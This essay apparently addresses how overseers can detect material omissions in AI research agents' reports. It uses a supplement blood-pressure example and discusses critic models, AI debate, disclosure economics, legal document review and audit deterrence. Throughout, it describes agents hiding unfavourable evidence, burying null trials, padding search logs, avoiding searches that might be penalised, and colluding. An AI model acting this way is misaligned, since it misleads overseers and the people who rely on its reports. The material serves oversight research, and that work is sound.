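The opposing model must also be free to accept the report. If it is rewarded only when it objects, it will object to good reports too. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the answer it was reviewing.

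### One exchange about blood pressure

Suppose the opposing model can search the whole archive. It takes the seven null trials from the log, then searches for the supplement's chemical name and finds five more. It adds three weaker objections: the rat study the agent opened, a conference abstract about one of the 12 trials, and a paper that contains the words "no significant change". All 15 objections pass the software's checks.

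The agent concedes seven of the null trials but argues that the other five used too low a dose to count. It also says that the relevance rule excludes rat studies, that the abstract describes a trial already on the list, and that "no significant change" refers to heart rate in a trial that never measured blood pressure.

The judge now has to review eight disputed documents out of 10,025. The agent is right about the last three. The five low-dose trials count, however, because the overseer wrote the relevance rule before opening the report, and the rule admits trials at any dose. The 12 accepted trials lower the average by 1.3 mmHg, from 5 to 3.7, so the omission is material. Without the low-dose trials, the change would have been 0.9 mmHg and the report would have passed.

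Software can't replace the reply, because a quotation can be accurate but misleading out of context, as the heart-rate quotation was. The exchange left 13 of the missing studies undiscovered. The overseer has good grounds to reject the report but shouldn't adopt 3.7 mmHg as the answer, because the average across all 50 studies is 3 mmHg.

### Why opposed interests should bring out the evidence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model, the parties choose what to disclose, but the decision maker can verify it.

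In the blood-pressure case, the agent's goal is for the judge to settle on a high figure, and the opposing model's goal is a low one. If the judge is about to settle on 3.7 mmHg, the true figure of 3 is better for the opposing model, which can bring the judge to it by disclosing the other 13 missing studies. If the judge is about to settle on 2 mmHg, the true figure is better for the agent, which can disclose whatever favourable trials the judge hasn't seen. One of the models therefore has a reason to disclose more whenever the judge is about to settle on a wrong figure.

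The same reasoning protects the agent from an opposing model that cites evidence selectively. If the archive also held 12 unused trials with an average fall of 9 mmHg, such a model would mention only the 12 null trials. The agent could answer with the 12 favourable ones, and adding all 24 would return the average to exactly 5 mmHg.

Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between the parties is not generally enough when the decision maker is naive or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less prior knowledge and less skill at seeing through their strategies, and may need none.

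The argument applies to research agents only under four conditions, each of which can fail: both models know the evidence, their interests are opposed, the judge can verify what they disclose, and the judge can take it in and weigh it.

### Evidence that neither model has

An opposing model can have access to an archive without knowing everything in it. The opposing model never found 13 of the missing studies, although it could have opened any of them. Two models that make correlated errors may overlook the same studies. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) model two opposed parties who have to search for evidence before they can use it. An opposing model must also put effort into searching, and if its reward depends only on whether the report fails, it has no reason to continue once it has found enough to make the report fail.

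A judge might learn something from a model's silence. Suppose the judge knows that another trial exists and that its result is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6 mmHg. If the judge is certain that the model has read it, the model can't gain by staying silent. If the judge took silence to mean an average result, 3 mmHg, any model with a better result would have a reason to disclose it. The models that stayed silent would then have results below 3, averaging 1.5, so those with results above 1.5 would disclose them too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until silence can only mean a result of 0.

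It stops early if the agent might not have found the trial. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers why company managers might withhold news that would cost the company nothing to reveal. One reason is that shareholders can't be sure the managers have any. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) describe the result as a "benefit of doubt" that lets some informed managers stay silent.

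In the example, suppose there is a 25% chance that the agent never found the trial. An agent that did find it will disclose a result above 2 mmHg and withhold anything lower. Half of the silent agents then never found the trial, and for them the expected result is 3 mmHg. The other half are withholding results between 0 and 2 mmHg, which average 1 mmHg. The judge's best estimate after silence is therefore 2 mmHg, so an agent that conceals a result of 0 raises the judge's estimate by 2 mmHg compared with disclosing it.

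A search log removes this doubt for any document it lists as opened, so the blood-pressure agent can't claim that it never found the two null trials it read. But for the 18 missing studies that no query returned, the judge can't tell whether silence means anything.

Adding a second party doesn't solve the problem of omission. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) describes an arbitrator who sets a plaintiff's compensation using what the plaintiff and the defendant choose to submit. The arbitrator can't verify what each side knows, so the unravelling argument fails. If neither model mentions a null trial, the judge should conclude only that neither chose to mention one.

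### Facts that hurt both sides

Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition behind Milgrom and Roberts's result, which is that someone must want the truth known, whatever it is. Opposed interests don't guarantee this when the truth favours neither side.

If all 50 trials used a blood-pressure monitor that gave unreliable readings, and a document in the archive shows this, the right conclusion is that nobody knows whether the supplement works. The agent is trying to convince the judge that it does. If the opposing model is rewarded only for proving that it doesn't, mentioning the monitor would help neither model's case. The overseer can avoid this by rewarding the opposing model for any material change to the conclusion or to the confidence in it, in either direction.

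Giving both models the same sources won't get either one to mention a document that would end the contest. Suppose the overseer cancels the exchange and rewards neither model if the pool of sources is unsound, and one document shows that the archive lost a third of its files. Both models then do better by ignoring that document. The overseer should test the pool separately, or reward evidence that it is unsound.

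The models might also collude. AI safety researchers usually worry about this in training, but economists have considered it among managers who can fabricate data at some cost. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that consulting people with opposed interests in public, one after another, is the only arrangement that is efficient, minimal and robust to collusion. The exchange described above is also sequential, since the agent sees every objection before replying. But the result depends on the interests being opposed, and a company that supplies both models may prefer a report that finds no problems.

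A party may gain by withholding some of the evidence in its favour. *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) finds that a lawyer's advice has no effect on the outcome if lawyers always disclose everything favourable, but can shift the outcome in the client's favour if the lawyer can credibly advise suppressing some of that evidence. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that the opposing model has presented all the evidence for its side.

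### A judge with limited patience

In the argument from opposed interests, a party can always disclose enough to correct the judge, but a real judge will stop reading at some point. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model two debaters who can reveal only true facts, and a judge who takes each fact at face value, ignoring how the debaters chose it.

Suppose two debaters never lie, and each may reveal N facts to a judge. If the correct answer depends on no more than N facts, the debate produces it, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the judge's answer can be as wrong as possible in the worst case, entirely because of what the judge didn't hear.

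Limiting how much evidence each model may present can also create a false balance. Suppose an archive holds 40 relevant trials that average 5 mmHg and 10 that average 1 mmHg, so the true average is 4.2 mmHg. If each model may present only ten trials, the judge sees ten of each kind and estimates 3 mmHg, which differs from the true average by more than the margin.

Kovařík and Carey give a formula for this when the pieces of evidence are independent. The judge's confidence, measured in log-odds (a scale on which independent evidence adds up), will be wrong by

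evidence left unsaid for the claim − evidence left unsaid against it

Suppose there are 25 favourable and 25 unfavourable trials, and each model discloses ten from its own side. Each then leaves out 15, and these omissions cancel out if all the trials carry equal weight. If there are 40 favourable trials and 10 unfavourable ones, the omissions don't cancel out, because 30 favourable trials are left out and no unfavourable ones.

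A judge can test a debate by running it again with the speaking order reversed. In this model, if the order makes a large difference, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence that it is. In the example with 40 and 10 trials, the judge would reach 3 mmHg whichever model spoke first.

### Objections that are true but trivial

The report leaves out 10,000 documents, so an opposing model could make 10,000 true objections, one for each document. If the judge only counted objections, they would reject every report. To read all the objections, they would have to read the archive.

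Some objections also take longer to answer than to make. Kovařík and Carey describe a debater who raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. In the blood-pressure case, the opposing model might cite a published concern about the largest trial and leave out a later letter that resolved it. The agent must then use part of its reply to explain the letter, and a series of such objections could exhaust the judge's patience.

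The overseer can discourage this by rewarding the opposing model for how much its accepted documents change the conclusion, minus a small penalty for each document it submits. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 mmHg. The first null trial lowers the average by about 0.15 mmHg and the twentieth by just over 0.05, so the opposing model gains by submitting up to 20 null trials but loses by submitting a rat study or a duplicate.

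The penalty for submitting a trial has to be low. At 0.2 mmHg, it would exceed the credit for any typical null trial, so the opposing model would submit none of them, and a report that left out half the evidence would pass.

The overseer should score the list as a whole, because some documents matter only together, such as the equipment list and the engineering article about the faulty monitor. If the overseer scored those two separately, the opposing model would lose money on both.

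It also helps to require the opposing model to give its strongest objections first. Suppose the accepted objections have lowered the average by 0.4 mmHg, the latest lowered it by 0.05, and five remain. If the effects add up and none of the remaining objections is stronger than the latest, those five can lower the average by at most another 0.25 mmHg. The total can't reach the 1 mmHg margin, so the judge can stop reading.

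### Debating a claim about the whole archive

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using such contests to supervise AI. Two agents argue in front of a human judge, and one wins exactly as much as the other loses. The paper's central claim, which it presents as a hypothesis to test, is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both agents should be to tell the truth and look for details or counterarguments that the other has missed.

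"AI safety via debate" describes an experiment that is relevant to omission because the debaters could mislead only by choosing which true facts to reveal. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, named different digits and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a trained image classifier. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits when it saw six pixels chosen at random. When the debaters chose the pixels, the truthful one won 88.9% of the time.

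This comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge only had to choose between two digits instead of ten. In another version, where the judge considered all ten digits and the liar didn't have to commit to one in advance, the truthful debater won 74.4% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% for random pixels, 85.2% with commitment and 59.7% without it. Some of the benefit of commitment probably carries over to research agents, which is a reason to finalize the report before the opposing model sees it.

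The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. A truthful debater therefore couldn't disprove a claim that the digit was an 8 by showing that part of the 8's outline was missing, and Irving and colleagues suspect that this explains why successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. If an exchange allowed only positive findings, it would be similarly hard to use a null result.

Debate can also settle a claim about thousands of documents by reading one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but it also works for counting relevant studies. Omitting nine relevant studies would be material, so the agent has to claim that the archive holds at most 33, the 25 it cited and eight others. The exchange then goes as follows.

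1. The agent divides the archive into halves and states the most relevant studies that each half could contain, with the two limits adding up to no more than 33.
2. The archive really contains 50, so at least one of the limits must be too low. The opposing model chooses that half.
3. The agent divides the chosen half again and states new limits, and the opposing model again chooses a part whose limit is too low.
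4. After at most 14 divisions, one document remains. The agent has said that it isn't relevant, and the judge reads it to find out.

If the archive contains 33 or fewer relevant studies, the agent can win by stating correct limits at every step. The method also builds in the margin, so the opposing model can't win by finding one or two extra studies. But the method needs an opposing model that knows roughly where the missing studies are.

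Judging a report is harder when its conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. In an ordinary debate, a debater can win by exposing one flaw in the other's case, even though a single missing null trial doesn't make the blood-pressure report misleading. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. They also suggest letting one debater summarise all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the evidence combines by simple addition, and are less sure about other cases.

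### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An opposing model can sometimes detect that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater argues for a false claim through many plausible steps, at least one of which is false, and neither debater can find the false step. A judge who expects the opponent to identify the mistake will side with the dishonest debater.

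An opposing model can expose a simple omission just by producing the missing document. Its task is harder when the agent argues that the missing evidence doesn't matter. For example, the agent might admit leaving out 12 null trials, then present a statistical model with 200 adjustments that gives them almost no weight. The opposing model may be confident that the result is absurd but unable to identify the faulty adjustment.

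The contest over the archive has a similar weakness. The opposing model might be able to estimate from a random sample that about 25 studies are missing, but not locate the rest. It then can't reliably choose the half with the false limit, and might lose to an agent that can identify which parts of the archive to keep it away from.

Elasky and colleagues cite two later protocols by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. The first, from 2023, is designed so that an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. The second, prover-estimator debate (2025), deals with obfuscation more directly. One debater breaks a claim into steps, and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the false one. That would suit an opposing model that knows roughly how much evidence is missing but not which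 documents contain it. Both results are theoretical and rest on formal assumptions, so a language model given the same instructions may not behave as the theory predicts.

The simplest defence is to limit the arguments the agent may use. If the overseer fixes the relevance rule and the averaging method in advance, the agent can't introduce 200 adjustments in its reply.

### When the judge cannot see the source

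Many debate experiments give the debaters a text that the judge can't read. The judge is then like an overseer who has a report but not the documents behind it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct.

Two early studies by Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) then tested debate on questions about long passages that the judge could not read. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate can do better than a single adviser in this setting because the debaters bring out evidence from the passage. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller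 gains.

These results suggest that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge, not from helping the judge reason about it. That is disappointing for someone hoping to supervise a mathematician far beyond their own ability, but more encouraging for a completeness check, which is meant to find evidence the judge hasn't seen.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge 121 factual claims. Participants gave an answer, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one adviser, then answered again. GPT-4o, now an old model, played every debater and adviser, and received reference sources to cite.

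| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Each method had 448 sessions. Debate's final advantage was about 10 percentage points overall and 15.2 for judges with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

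The single adviser did badly partly because Rahman and colleagues made it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. But those sessions show how persuasive an unopposed case can be. In 140 of them, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, and the judge still had the right answer at the end in only 49.3% of these. An overseer who reads a one-sided report without hearing from an opposing model may be in a similar position.

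After a debate, AI judges were right 69.8% of the time by default, about the same as people. Their accuracy rose to 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave them personas modelled on human judges.

### Does the judge check what the opponent says?

Elasky and colleagues studied a different case, in which a weaker model judged a stronger model's answer to a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle. The judge could see both the problem and the answer, so nothing was hidden. The stronger model also played a critic, which then agreed or disagreed with the answer.

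Adding the critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The scores give equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The critics in the pairs that improved were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims.

The judges in the unsuccessful pairs tended to summarise the critic instead. In a review of correct verdicts, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. An opposing model could therefore make a judge less careful, although five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. An overseer can guard against this risk by requiring the judge to open every disputed document before deciding.

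In the successful pairs, all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument changed the verdict in no more than 6% of cases. A single list of objections may therefore be enough for questions that the judge can check directly. Letting the agent reply still seems worthwhile when the critic objects to an omission, because the agent may have information showing that the document is irrelevant, as it did with the heart-rate trial.

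A judge who checks the evidence may still respond to how a debater presents it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories with known culprits. Both debaters had the whole story, but the judges hadn't read it. Each debater opened with true facts selected to favour its own suspect. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's later arguments to rely on anchoring (repeating early information), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. There were 68 debates in all, and each of the 369 participants judged one.

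The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this gap, because that debater always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. If order did cause the gap, any fixed speaking order would be a serious problem.

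Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. The people who noticed the physical evidence may have been better judges to begin with, so this doesn't prove that telling judges to look for it would help. But it does fit the idea of having the judge apply a written relevance rule to specific passages instead of deciding which model argued better.

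### Measuring omissions directly

None of these experiments measures how many omissions an opposing model finds. They measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict, how confident the judge is, or how much rhetoric shifts the verdict. Elasky and colleagues also measure how well the critic recognises wrong answers to coding problems, but that is different from finding missing evidence. In the detective experiment, both sides selected their facts, but the results don't show which important facts neither side mentioned or whether the judges noticed.

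Accuracy is a poor substitute because a report can be right about the main question and still leave out material evidence. All 50 blood-pressure studies together show an average fall of 3 mmHg, so a judge who says the supplement lowers blood pressure is correct, even without noticing that the report exaggerates the effect by two-thirds.

For a direct test, researchers would take reports that experts had found complete and delete enough evidence from half of them to create material omissions. They would count how many of those omissions the opposing model raised, how many of those raised the judge accepted, and how often the judge wrongly rejected an untouched report. If the opposing model raised 80% of the omissions and the judge accepted 80% of those, the exchange would catch 64% of all the omissions. The separate figures would show whether the overseer needed a better opposing model or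 a better judge.

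## What the checks cost and how to combine them

An overseer could read the search log, sample the unused documents, repeat the search and bring in an opposing model, but few reports justify all four. The checks take very different amounts of effort, mainly because some need much more human reading than others.

The table shows roughly how long the checks take for the blood-pressure report. At two minutes per document, 300 documents take 10 hours and 1,200 take 40.

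| | Reading the log | Sampling unused documents | Repeating the search | Opposing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses it can reach | Studies the agent found but left out | Any loss within the pool | Any study the second searcher finds | Any study the opposing model finds |
| Needed from the developer | The complete log | Nothing, if the overseer has the archive | Nothing, if the overseer has the archive | The log, the agent's search tool and its replies |
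| Human reading | 20 documents, 40 minutes | 300 documents, 10 hours, or 1,200, 40 hours | About 60 results, 2 hours | About 15 objections, 30 minutes |
| Computing cost | About $1 | None, or about $140 if a model labels every unused document | About $16 | About $16 |
| Typical false alarm | A study the agent was right to exclude | An irrelevant document that an assessor accepts | A second write-up of a trial the report already cites | A true but trivial objection |
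| Typical false reassurance | A clean log from an agent that never searched for the evidence | A sample that happens to miss every omission | Two searches that miss the same studies | An opposing model that gives up too soon |

The computing costs use prices from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, which lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, or half that for work that can wait to be run in a batch. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If each document has 5,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens about it, labelling 10,000 documents in a batch costs about $138. The table's costs for the second search and the opposing model are each based on 3 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. The discounts on Anthropic's price page imply lower input prices for two newer models, at $4 per million tokens for Opus 5.5 and $2 for Sonnet 5.5.

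A person would need 333 hours to read the same 10,000 documents, which would cost about $13,300 at $40 an hour. If a model reads them instead, someone still has to recheck the documents it accepts. That takes about four hours if the model wrongly accepts 1% of the irrelevant documents, and about 58 hours if it wrongly accepts 17%, the rate for the legal review tool aiR. An overseer choosing a model for this job should therefore worry more about its error rate than its price.

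### What document review costs in litigation

Companies involved in lawsuits have long paid for this kind of reading. Pace and Zakaras of RAND, a US research organisation, collected costs from 57 cases at eight very large companies for *Where the Money Goes* (2012). Document review typically accounted for 73% of the cost of producing electronic evidence, processing for 19% and collection for 8%. The companies were not a representative sample, and the figures are old.

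Two minutes per document is not especially slow for a human reviewer. The fastest rate that Pace and Zakaras considered plausible was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In that time, a trained speed reader can skim about a page and a half and understand half of it.

More recent prices come from ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), which reports what 53 people in the industry, nearly all in the US, thought market rates were. The most common estimate for human review was $0.50 to $1.00 per document, though about a third of respondents didn't know. For review with generative AI, it was $0.26 to $0.50, and ComplexDiscovery describes $0.11 to $0.50 as the competitive range.

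At those rates, AI review of the 10,000 unused documents would cost between $1,100 and $5,000, about 8 to 36 times the $138 in model charges. Some of the difference may pay for quality control, but buyers often don't know what the fee covers. About 40% of respondents couldn't say how their contracts handled documents that the AI failed to process. Another 19% said those documents went to manual review at standard rates.

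Benjamin Chi of the law firm Finnegan expects AI review to become a cheap standard feature, because the large platforms have begun including it in their basic price. One respondent to the survey warned that vendors might instead raise prices if computing remains expensive.

Sampling can also cost far more than reading the sampled documents. In *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, Spirit spent about $108,000 on vendors and $31,000 on lawyers for three sampling exercises. The first two covered only about 400 documents each, so reading was probably a small part of the bill. An overseer whose archive is already searchable avoids much of this expense.

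### How courts limit the search

US federal courts limit discovery to what is "proportional to the needs of the case", so a party doesn't have to find every relevant document. The text of the rule, reproduced in *Rule 26* by the industry group EDRM, lists six factors: the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the evidence would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

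In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied this rule to an elusion test. The plaintiffs were suing a drug company over its prices and wanted it to sample the documents that its keyword search had not returned. The company objected that this would be expensive but gave no evidence. The court ruled that the sample was reasonable and proportionate in a case with so much at stake, and added that the company could return to court if it had evidence of the burden.

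The sample in that case had to meet the legal industry's usual margin of error of 2 percentage points, which requires about 2,400 documents, or 80 hours of review at two minutes each. The *Order on ESI and Document Production* (2020), from a different lawsuit, allows a margin of 4 points. The wider margin requires only about 600 documents, or 20 hours, but makes the estimate even less useful when relevant documents are rare.

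In *Lawson*, the court refused to order a company, Spirit, to produce more documents after its search reached an estimated recall of 85%. Lawson, Spirit's former chief executive, claimed that the company owed him $39 million to $53 million. At his request, Spirit used software and human reviewers to search about 322,000 documents, at a cost of about $600,000. Only 3.3% were responsive (covered by his requests), and many of those had little to do with the dispute. Lawson wanted the remaining responsive documents but wouldn't pay for them.

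The court also made Lawson pay for the review that Spirit had already done. The final bill was almost $850,000, according to Consilio's *Pursuit of Overbroad Discovery Leads to Cost Shifting of Almost $850,000*. The review had cost less than 2% of the amount in dispute, which the court agreed was not necessarily unreasonable. But the court objected because Spirit had already spent heavily on the same subject and earlier samples had shown that the review was likely to find little. An overseer should likewise consider what the next check is likely to find, as well as how much is at stake.

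A small, targeted search can be proportionate when a large one isn't. In the 2023 patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, one company sampled 2,397 of about 590,000 documents it had not produced and found two relevant ones. Philip Favro, the special master the court had appointed to handle such disputes, estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained in the set, which had since grown to 662,502. He thought searching the whole set at random for so few would seem disproportionate. But one new search term had returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro ordered the company to review the 50 documents that another term had returned.

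Even a fair sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about 89% of the time. So although he took them as a reason to doubt the elusion test, its sample may well have been sound but unsuited to finding a small group of documents that share a few words.

### An order of work for three budgets

An overseer should therefore start with the checks that need the least reading and cover the most promising places, and leave the large random sample until last. In one such plan for the blood-pressure report, the overseer adds the new studies from each step to those already found and stops as soon as they change the average by more than 1 mmHg.

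| Budget | Step | Reading time | Result that leads to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 10 hours | 1. Read what the agent found but did not cite | 40 minutes | The omissions are within the margin |
| | 2. Judge the opposing model's objections | 30 minutes | The total is still within the margin |
| | 3. Read 250 documents that match search terms the agent never used | 8 hours 20 minutes | The total is still within the margin, and the decision justifies a larger budget |
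| Medium, about 40 hours | 4. Check a second searcher's results | 2 hours | The second search adds too little to exceed the margin |
| | 5. Read a random sample of 850 unused documents | 28 hours 20 minutes | The sample is empty, but the decision needs stronger assurance |
| Large, about 106 hours | 6. Extend the random sample to 2,830 documents | 66 hours | None, because this is the last step |

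In the running case, the change is still just within the margin after step 1 finds seven null trials. The opposing model adds five more in step 2, which push the change past the margin, so the overseer can reject the report after 70 minutes of reading.

If the opposing model had found nothing new, step 3 would almost certainly have settled the matter. About 500 unused documents mention the supplement's chemical name, including at least 13 of the missing studies that the log didn't reveal. Reading a random half of these documents would turn up six or seven of those studies, and two more would be enough.

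The medium and large budgets are for reports that pass the early steps. Each relevant study in the sample of 850 represents about 12 in the archive, so finding even one is a warning. The overseer should use that study's wording to search for similar ones before drawing a larger sample. Finding no relevant studies in the sample of 850 can't rule out a material omission. Ruling one out takes the full sample of 2,830, and the overseer has to commit to that target before starting.

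### When to stop and report the uncertainty

Once an omission is material, the overseer has a reason to reject the report, and further reading only helps to work out the right answer. The harder case is a report in which no check has found a material omission. The next check is then worth its cost if

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the report has a material omission, d is the chance that the check would detect it, L is the loss from wrongly accepting the report, and c is the cost of the check.

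Suppose that after step 4 the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that 25 studies are missing. The sample of 850 would cost about $1,130 at $40 an hour and would find at least one of the 25 studies 89% of the time. It is worth running only if accepting a misleading report would cost more than about $12,700. The cost would easily be that high for a hospital deciding what to prescribe, but it might not be for someone writing a magazine article about supplements. The 10% is a guess, so the overseer should try a few other values before relying on the result.

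When the next check isn't worth doing, the overseer should say what remains unknown instead of writing "no omissions found". If a sample of 850 documents contained no relevant studies, the overseer could write that the archive might still contain up to 33 (with 95% confidence), and that if 33 were missed and showed an average fall of 1 mmHg, the overall average would be about 2.7 mmHg instead of 5. The statement should also name the archive, its date and who judged the documents. A reader can then decide whether a fall of 2.7 mmHg would change anything.

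### Random audits as a deterrent

A company that produces thousands of reports can't check them all this thoroughly. It can audit a few at random and penalise the omissions it finds, in the hope of discouraging the others. Leaving out evidence still pays if

gain > a × d × penalty

where a is the chance of an audit and d is the chance that the audit detects the omission. Suppose the overseer audits one report in ten by sampling 300 unused documents, which has a 53% chance of finding at least one of the 25 missing studies. Only 5.3% of such omissions would come to light, so the penalty must be about 19 times the gain. If an omission were worth $100 to the developer, the penalty would have to be about $1,900.

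For a fixed amount of reading, many small audits deter better than a few large ones, because the first few hundred documents sampled add more to the chance of detection than later ones do. Sampling 1,200 documents for one report in ten takes an average of four hours per report, and the penalty must be about 10 times the gain to deter omissions. Sampling 300 documents for four reports in ten takes the same time, but the penalty only has to be about five times the gain.

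Finding one missing study should lead to a fuller check, and the penalty should apply only if the omission is material. Even if a report were missing only three studies, there would still be about a 9% chance that a sample of 300 would include one of them.

The inequality assumes a decision maker who knows the odds and cares about the penalty, and a trained model may do neither. Auditing its finished reports affects the model only if someone uses the results to retrain it or to decide whether to keep using it. If audit results feed into its training reward, the model doesn't have to know the odds, because training will tend to favour omissions as long as they earn more reward on average, after penalties, than complete reports.

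Rare, heavy penalties are also a clumsy way to train a model, because about 95% of omissions would still go unpunished. A developer can instead build practice archives in which it already knows every relevant document, and check every report automatically. The penalty then needs to be only slightly larger than the gain from an omission. The developer would still need to audit real reports at random to see whether the training carried over to them.

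If the penalty is a refund or a lost contract, it falls on the developer, who can respond by changing the model. But the developer shouldn't run the audits. The Rockford court observed that parties sometimes prefer not to know what a sample would show, because a bad result costs them money. Someone independent should choose which reports to audit, and only after the reports are final.

None of this deters accidental omissions. An agent that misses studies because it doesn't know the supplement's chemical name gains nothing from the omission, and it can't learn the name from the threat of a penalty. Training on audit results might still teach it to look for alternative names, but that wouldn't be deterrence.

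### How rewarding completeness can backfire

An agent can pass a completeness check by citing everything. If a report cited all 50 relevant studies and 200 irrelevant documents, the overseer would need almost seven extra hours to follow the irrelevant citations. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this tendency in their tests on survey papers, where newer agents raised their recall mainly by listing more papers. Litigation has a similar problem for a different reason. In *Lawson*, only 9,128 of the 23,951 documents that Spirit produced or withheld as privileged were responsive. The rest were included because they belonged with a responsive document, as an attachment belongs with its email.

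The small penalty that discourages an opposing model from making trivial objections could also apply to each irrelevant citation in a report.

A report can also cite contrary evidence without letting it affect the conclusion. The blood-pressure agent could list all 25 null trials in one sentence near the end and still claim an average fall of 5 mmHg. A check that only counted documents would pass this report. Direct evidence of such behaviour is scarce, but the models in *JANUS* did something similar by keeping nearly all the adverse facts while putting the favourable ones earlier. The overseer can catch the problem in the blood-pressure report by applying the agreed averaging method to the trials it cites, which would give a fall of 3 mmHg instead of the claimed 5.

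An agent might also run searches only to make its log look thorough, for example by searching for "no effect" and ignoring the results. There seems to be no published evidence of agents doing this to satisfy an auditor. But Xiao and Yu found that one model, when told to look for contrary evidence, opened more of it and then gave less accurate answers, so opening contrary evidence doesn't guarantee a better report. An overseer should therefore give no credit for queries alone. Studies known to the overseer but not to the agent are a better test, because the agent gets credit only if it finds and uses them.

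Punishing only the omissions that appear in the log gives an agent in training an incentive to avoid searches that might return unfavorable results. The blood-pressure agent would be penalized for omitting the seven null trials it found, but not the 18 it never looked for. Auditors therefore need to combine log checks with at least one check that covers documents outside the log.

### The burden on an honest agent

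A complete report takes much longer to check than one with material omissions. When 25 studies are missing from the blood-pressure report, an overseer who reads unused documents in random order will find the first missing study after about 385 documents on average, or 13 hours. If a second archive of the same size really does favour the supplement and the agent has reported everything relevant, the overseer has to read 2,830 documents, or 94 hours' worth, to rule out a material omission.

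Surprising conclusions need even more checking. Suppose an overseer believes that 10% of ordinary reports and 50% of surprising ones omit 25 studies, and that the rest omit none. If a sample of 300 turns up no omitted studies, the chance of an omission falls to 5% for an ordinary report but only to 32% for a surprising one. Getting the surprising report down to 4% takes a clean sample of 1,200. An honest agent's report therefore needs 40 hours of checking instead of 10 if its result is surprising.

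That extra work is reasonable if surprising reports omit evidence more often. But the 50% may reflect only the overseer's existing opinion of the supplement. If long audits also delay the agent or lower its reward, it will learn to report what overseers expect. The overseer should therefore never penalise an agent for an audit it passes, and should test the 50% figure against the results of random audits of both surprising and unsurprising reports.

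The overseer should also set the end point before starting, because otherwise someone who dislikes the conclusion can always ask for one more search. Favro's order requires the party asking for documents to explain why it needs them, and the party resisting to support its claims about cost with hard information. An overseer who wants to go beyond the agreed checks could likewise name the evidence that might be missing and where it might be. For example, they would have good reason to continue if the agent never searched for the chemical name, but not if they simply didn't believe the result.
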